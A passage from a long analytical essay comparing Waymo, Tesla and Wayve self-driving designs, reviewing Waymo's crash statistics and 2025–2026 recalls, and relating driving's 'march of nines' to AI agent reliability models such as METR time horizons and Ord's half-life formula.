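Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model would be "grading its own homework". But the driving model, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model is wrong about something, such as how far a car slides on wet leaves, the driving model may make the mistake, the simulator may not show the consequences, and the Critic may miss it. This is the flawed test that Zhang and colleagues describe. Real driving reduces the danger because a car can skid on the road even when the simulator predicts it won't.

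The benefit of the validation layer similarly depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the driving model's. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once in a million miles, and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a billion miles. But if half of the dangerous trajectories occur because the encoder missed an object, and the validation layer relies on the same encoder, one would get through about every 2 million miles.

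Waymo describes the layer as independent, but its December description lists signals for trajectory validation among the world decoder's outputs, which suggests that the layer depends partly on the network it checks. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, called the layer an AI-based system that tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. Even an AI-based check can be much easier to verify than the driver, since testing whether a path crosses an occupied space is simpler than choosing a good path.

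### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

Thirumalai's ten lessons, published in August 2026, argued partly against Waymo's rivals. He told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that Waymo had found purely end-to-end systems not safe enough for a fleet of its size. He said that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after a mistake.

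He used "pure end-to-end system" to mean a single network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo objects that nobody can see how such a network reaches a decision, so its developer can't establish that it is safe. Waymo also defends lidar, radar and detailed maps in its published lessons. According to Thirumalai, Waymo found in training experiments that its models perceived their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of the three removed.

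Waymo also thinks that improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver is a "false summit", because some problems appear only when no driver is there to compensate for them. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as a criticism of Tesla, although Waymo's post does not name the company.

Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its judgement carries some weight. But it published no failure rates for the end-to-end systems it tried, and no comparison of its system with and without the validation layer. The end-to-end systems may have fallen short because of how Waymo built them.

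### The case for one large network

Tesla used to divide driving into separate parts, which were easier to debug, but it replaced that code with an end-to-end network a couple of years before Lee's article. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said the company switched because "codifying human values was really difficult". A driver constantly weighs trade-offs, such as a small delay against passengers' comfort, and no programmer can write a rule for every case.

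Wayve has worked this way since it began in 2017. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argued in TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) that programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. People, he said, stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what comes next. The commenter gave Vance a similar answer, that a driver can slow down for something puzzling without knowing what it is. Whether a network learns that habit from recordings has to be tested.

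Wayve also expects a single network to move to new places faster, since nobody has to map the roads or write code for local habits. It has collected a good deal of evidence for this:

- In data that ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, Wayve's model approached its British performance on American roads after 500 hours of additional US driving data.
- One model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining or detailed maps, according to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025).
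- In a February funding announcement, Wayve (2026) put the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan within a year.

Some of the cities were newer to the model than others. Wayve slides by Simone Fabris list Minato in Tokyo as having no earlier data, and Seattle and Vancouver as having sparse data. The US result suggests that local data still mattered, at least for that earlier version.

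J. Dickmann, an independent engineering consultant, spent a December morning in one of Wayve's test cars in Leonberg, Germany. Dickmann (2025) wrote in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that the ride turned healthy scepticism into "cautious optimism" and that Wayve had already solved a surprising number of hard problems.

All this is good evidence that the network generalizes to new streets, which many people doubted before 2022, but it is weak evidence about safety. If a car drove 1,000 miles in each of 500 cities, it would cover 500,000 miles, slightly less than the average distance between crashes in the US. Even a perfect record over that distance would provide almost no evidence about how often the car would have a serious crash.

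### How different the systems are

Lee argued in December 2025 that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov had pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how many parts it has. When Waymo trains its system, error signals pass from the world decoder back through the VLM and the sensor fusion encoder, so its driving model is also end-to-end by this definition. Lee thought that without the sensor fusion encoder, it would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's.

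The rivals' networks may also be less uniform than their advertising suggests. One of Wayve's diagrams includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 the company wrote about training an emergency reflex that could use additional sensors. By July 2026, TimesLIVE had reported that Wayve's network also produces a safety map of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Tesla's network can output the positions of objects, road boundaries, speed limits and a decision in plain language, according to HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*, which describes a talk by Elluswamy. Engineers can inspect such outputs, but a network may drive without relying on them, as Alpamayo did with its explanations.

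| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design | Fast encoder and VLM feeding a shared decoder | One large network | One large network with a safety sub-system |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Depends on the carmaker |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as an extra input | No | No |
| Separate check of each trajectory | Yes | Unclear | Safety map, but its independence is unclear |

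Lee's account fits the published designs well. All three companies now rely on large learned models, so the success or failure of one company would be little evidence of whether such models can drive. The remaining dispute is over whether a car also needs lidar, maps and a separate safety check. Dolgov told Lee that a single network is an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Anguelov was more cautious and said there was no consensus yet on whether a single component is best.

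Customers and outside experts are divided as well. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was hard to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at Warwick, expected end-to-end systems to be faster to develop but would not call either approach safer. Warwick and Wayve have developed a framework for testing driving datasets, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Koopman thought several approaches might work, but he expected that deploying driverless cars safely across the US would take at least a decade and probably need new inventions.

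### Launches and commercial interests

On September 3, 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering rides anywhere in London except the airports (Wayve, 2026). Drivers remain on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). In June, Wayve's Kaity Fischer said that the company would build up a safety record with supervised rides before removing the drivers, and that it had set no strict date for this (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*).

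A few hours after Wayve's launch, Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs into paid service in Austin. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reported that the event was closed to the press and public. By September 22 Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to *让人类交出方向盘* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, but registrations don't show how many were carrying passengers without a human supervisor.

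Each company's technical position suits its business. Waymo has spent more than 15 years building its lead, and Axios noted that the safety standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with a long driving record. Tesla has sold many cars that rely only on cameras, and they would need new hardware to become robotaxis if lidar proves necessary. Lee noted that hopes for self-driving have also raised Tesla's share price.

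Wayve sells its software to carmakers whose vehicles differ in sensors, computers and markets, so it needs a system that adapts easily. It has raised $2.8 billion from investors including Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Nvidia. In September 2026 Mercedes also agreed to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

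## What driverless fleets have shown, 2020 to December 2026

Almost all the public evidence on how driverless cars perform comes from Waymo, because its American rivals don't publish the mileage researchers need to calculate crash rates. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study.

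Waymo's service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. A year later, Waymo reported over half a million rides a week, in a statement reprinted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Its fleet had driven 96 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 271 million by June 2026, so nearly two-thirds of the total came in those twelve months.

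A growing fleet also meets rare situations more often. By early 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, a surprise that occurs once every million miles, to use Koopman's example, would come up about four times a week. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about five times the size of that fleet, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The same surprise would then come up about 20 times a week, even if each car drove as well as before.

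### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a web page comparing the safety of its cars with that of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
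| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hit another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury, no other vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Waymo publishes rates and percentages for the first three rows, and the counts follow from them. The human column is an estimate, which Waymo builds in four steps:

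1. It takes police crash records and official mileage figures from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them, and counting crashes would make it look twice as bad.
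3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.
4. For injury crashes, it corrects for the 32% that people don't report to the police, according to a federal estimate.

The fourth step raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The human rate also varies a great deal from city to city. It is estimated at 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the human estimates differ.

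Some differences between the two groups remain. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. On the age of cars, it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by humans.

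As an independent check, IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

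The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the size of the benefit depends on what researchers count.

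IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said federal data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the study also left out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate.

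### What the mileage shows about deaths

At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about 3.3 deaths. Waymo has therefore covered the minimum distance in the RAND calculation. But that minimum applies only to a record without deaths, and the national rate includes freeways and country roads, which the safety page leaves out.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths, and its page includes them only in the category "serious injury or worse", where the evidence is better. Waymo had three such crashes over this distance, which is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the estimate for human drivers is right, Waymo has between about 85% and 99% fewer of these crashes than they would.

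Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because the same kinds of crash cause both. The exception would be a rare failure that is unusually deadly, such as driving at speed into a road crew. Even if a fleet had driven 271 million miles without such a crash, one or two would sharply raise its death rate.

### The 78 most serious recent crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines individual crashes instead of crash rates. It covers the 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

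| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Rear-end crashes stand out mostly because Waymo has eliminated so many of the other kinds. In the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers. In a couple of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo may have braked unexpectedly for something that wasn't there, but in 24 it was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. The crash descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, which may present its cars favourably.

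Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might share the blame. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away, and it was drop-off time. The child had minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

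Waymo's other mistakes nearly all involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't yet cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Two minutes later an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Two people reported back pain.

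Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not include that crash, because it leaves out freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Police records leave out the second kind for human drivers too, so that exclusion is fair, but it hides some of the harm from the mistake Waymo's cars are most prone to.

A stationary car can also do harm directly. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving would have been right there, but it was wrong in San Francisco in 2023, so no single rule about staying or moving after a collision covers both cases. In San Francisco, a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, stopped on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

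### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did so until a software update, widely released in September 2025, changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. After the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while children could still be crossing.

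Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

By late January 2026, Waymo had received at least four more citations in Austin after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked the company to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo had refused.

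One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12 and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading. The district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better around school buses than people do, but nobody can check this without knowing the number of encounters with school buses.

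On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), drawing on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

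### A power cut, floods and fireworks

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymos stopped and blocked traffic, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*. SFist reported at the time that the cars had been looking for human confirmation at intersections (article linked in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

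A made-up example shows how this can overwhelm a remote staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. About eight employees are then busy on average, so a staff of 20 can cope. If the cars instead ask at every dark traffic light, and each car reaches one every two minutes, the fleet needs 250 employees. With only 20, the queue grows, and the waiting cars block the ones behind them. A fix would have to let cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights without asking, and only another large power cut would fully test it.

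On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that could do the same. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, as an interim remedy.

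Despite these limits, Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets, so in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Maxwell mentions a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. When Waymo filed the recall that month, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

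On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As they tried to go home, Waymos blocked intersections and delayed some people for over three hours. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire, according to a New York Times report summarised in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Some cars ran out of charge while idling in traffic and needed towing, according to ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. The city knows the date of the fireworks a year ahead, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from the waterfront without improving their driving.

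### Emergency scenes

Four days later, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" he wrote (NHTSA (2026)). He called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency" and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions.

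The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be the target. In March a Waymo had blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. As The Verge Today pointed out, such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data, so they don't affect Waymo's published safety figures.

Waymo declined to comment to Axios. A month earlier, it had responded to a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents, including blocked emergency crews. Maxwell reported that Waymo called the incidents a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and said the vast majority of trips were uneventful.

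Morrison's objection is correct for a fleet. One driver may go months without coming across a fire or a shooting, but thousands of taxis in large cities meet emergency scenes constantly. Waymo's defence is also arithmetically correct, but it weights every ride equally, and delaying an ambulance on one ride in a million can do more harm than annoying a passenger on one in a thousand.

A related fault led to a collision on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo obeyed a hand signal to stop from a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, whom a person would have remembered, and the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo sent out a software fix between mid-September and early November and then filed a recall, but the fix is too new to judge.

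### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, starting with selected riders. One of the first passengers in Los Angeles told FOX 11 that the car kept mostly to the right and never exceeded 65 mph (*Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that the car sped up as it approached and that he thought he was going to die.

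In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The company stopped freeway service, updated 3,871 cars in June and resumed the service on June 25. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected a zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

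That fix lasted about three months. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

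On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued rides on city streets. It noted that the construction zone incidents, which it called "largely isolated", had caused no injuries or collisions.

By the end of November 2026, the five recalls stood as follows:

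| Recall filed | Cars | Fault | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was loading | Software, November 2025 | More violations; federal review since November 2026 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive | Cars entered flooded streets again in May |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software, June 2026 | Eleven more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
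| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway rides | Permanent fix not ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled stop | Software, September to November 2026 | Too early to judge |

### What the failures have in common

Hardly any of these failures involved an object the car had never encountered. School buses, cones, police officers and water are all familiar, and in several cases the car had detected the hazard, slowing for the flood and stopping for the bus. The mistake was in deciding which consideration mattered more, such as keeping out of a bus's way or waiting for it. Marcus's picture of a system that fails because it can't tell what it is looking at doesn't fit these cases as well as Elluswamy's remark that the hard part of driving is weighing one thing against another.

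Several of the cases also involve people suspending the normal rules of the road for a while, using a stop arm, a row of cones, an officer's hand or a line of patrol cars. A car has to follow these signals even when they conflict with everything it has learned about what usually happens on that stretch of road. The signals vary a lot because road crews and police officers improvise, which may be why the June software worked for a time and then failed on other closures. In the terms of Koopman's example, "construction zone" was a large family of different surprises, and the June fix didn't cover them all.

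The failures also came in groups. Seven Waymos made the same mistake on May 18, and hundreds stopped in the power cut. Suppose 100 cars reach a confusing closure, and each has a 1% chance of driving in. If 100 different people are driving, about one will drive in. If all the cars run the same software, there may be a 99% chance that none of them does and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is the same, but many cars failing at once can fill a construction site or gridlock a city.

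Identical software also has an advantage. Waymo took less than two weeks to change how all its cars behave around school buses, and human drivers could not all be retrained that quickly. But an earlier update to the whole fleet had introduced the fault.

These problems are compatible with the low crash rate because the cars are very good at avoiding collisions, even when they are somewhere they shouldn't be. None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told CNN that robotaxis were replacing one set of transport problems with another. Crash figures measure the decline in the old problems but don't capture new ones such as the closed-lane incidents.

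### How Waymo makes the task more bounded

Waymo achieved its results on a task it has deliberately limited. In November 2026 its cars drove in 15 metropolitan areas, on roads it had mapped, and had used freeways in only five of those areas. It restricts service further in heavy rain. When a limit proves too loose, Waymo can tighten it within hours, as it did after the San Antonio flood. It can also stop using an entire type of road, as it did with freeways.

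Tightening a limit is quicker and more certain than teaching the car a new skill, but the car still needs data on where the limits are. Most construction closures don't appear on any map until a crew sets them up. Limits can also create hazards at their edges. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote that a detour had taken the car to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly across a freeway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes, with other cars swerving around it, until a tow truck came. Understanding AI cites this as a second example of a car stopping dangerously when it reached the edge of its operating area.

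Remote workers help driverless cars with some of the open-ended part of the job. Waymo says this assistance is part of the reason its service could grow safely, and an outside audit found that the programme followed industry best practice. A US Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's safety page gives no figures for how often cars request help or how many people respond. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how much of the open-ended work people still do.

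The school bus incident in Austin shows that remote help doesn't guarantee a better decision. The car had correctly stopped and sent a remote employee the right question. It would have avoided the error by waiting until the bus's stop arm went in. Remote employees have a few seconds, a camera view and no direct experience of the street, so the car needs a rule for when to stay stopped despite their reply.

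### Tesla and the Chinese fleets

There is too little evidence on Tesla's robotaxis for a similar assessment. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but Tesla redacts most of the important details from its federal reports. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

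A clean record is hard to interpret when the distance driven is unknown. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin are involved in injury crashes at a rate of 3.25 vehicles per million miles. By RAND's method, a fleet would have to drive about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It isn't publicly known whether Tesla's cars drove that far without a human supervisor in those months. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it entered service in Austin in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

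Chinese companies are also expanding. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links to a report that Uber and China's Pony AI will put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. American crash-reporting rules don't apply in China or Europe, so comparing these fleets with Waymo would require mileage and crash counts that use the same definitions.

### What new cities show about generalization

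If Waymo's software had merely memorised the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco, its crash rate should have risen as it moved elsewhere. It didn't, at least in the two newer cities for which Waymo publishes results:

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
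| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes, so the true rate could be half or twice as high, but even twice the rate would be far below the human estimate. This is good evidence that skill at avoiding collisions carries over to new streets, with help from the mapping and testing before each launch. The skill also seems to hold up as the service grows within a city. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that the rate per mile was falling.

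Driverless cars still failed in new ways in new surroundings, though a new type of situation seems to matter more than a new city. Floods became a serious problem in Texas and Georgia, after years of service in drier places. The freeway failures happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, the two regions where Waymo had the most experience, because freeway closures were new to its cars.

Waymo's cars will next face larger changes in driving conditions. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, the company has laid the groundwork for service in more than 20 further cities, including Tokyo and London, where traffic drives on the left. Waymo also now carries passengers in Denver, which gets a lot of snow, unlike the five cities in the safety data.

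## Whether driving's history predicts the path of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Language models now work as agents that write and run software, manage files and carry out research tasks. Their work is more like driving than a chatbot's is, because they often act without a person checking each step. Driverless cars took well over a decade to go from impressive demonstrations to a limited service, and agents might follow the same path.

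In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, said he expected AI agents to take a decade to develop rather than a year, partly because of the history of driving, which he called a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. If a product needs five nines, its developers have done only a fifth of the work when they have a convincing demonstration that works 90% of the time. Karpathy thought that errors in software can be as serious as errors in driving, except in "vibe coding", where people let a model write a program without checking it closely.

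In 2023 Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum. She argued that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. The software update that sent Waymos past school buses fits both points. But Waymo's low crash rate shows that programmers' errors can do much less harm than drivers' errors.

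Newman, who writes about AI progress, has argued that people discover how large some problems are only by working on them. Nobody could have listed the freeway closures and emergency scenes that caused problems for Waymo's cars before large numbers of cars were driving. If office work is like this, today's tests of agents cover only the difficulties that researchers already know about, and forecasts based on them will predict success too early. The argument can't be used to predict a date, though, because it applies equally to a problem that is nearly solved and one that people have barely started working on.

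### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of agents comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times several people on each task, runs the agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length.

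*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour.

The comparison with driving depends on how quickly the horizon shrinks when users demand more than even odds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however much it has already done. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

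S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. A task twice as long squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the length at which success has probability p gives

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For p = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.0145, which reduces a horizon of 27 hours (1,620 minutes) to about 23 minutes. For p = 0.999, the ratio is 0.00144 and the horizon is just over 2 minutes. On this model, an agent with even odds of completing a software task that takes a person more than three working days is 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes.

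The model also gives a timetable for the march of nines. Requiring one more nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold, and it takes 3.3 doublings to make up that loss. At 3.6 months a doubling, agents gain a nine on tasks of a given length roughly every 12 months. Ord had estimated two years, because horizons were then doubling every seven months. Karpathy's rule is about how much work each nine takes, so nines can still arrive faster as companies put in more money and computation.

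### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord found that his formula, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's curve, which has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant rate predicts 0.32, which was within the margin of error.

A constant failure rate didn't fit human testers as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their chance of success would halve with every hour and a half, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

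Gus Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use for survival times and which lets the failure rate change:

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k).

The number s stretches the curve, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

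A failure rate that falls during a task raises agents' chance of success on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, where high reliability matters. The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. The middle column uses k = 0.6, the value Ord considered typical. The last column uses METR's type of curve, with a slope calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons.

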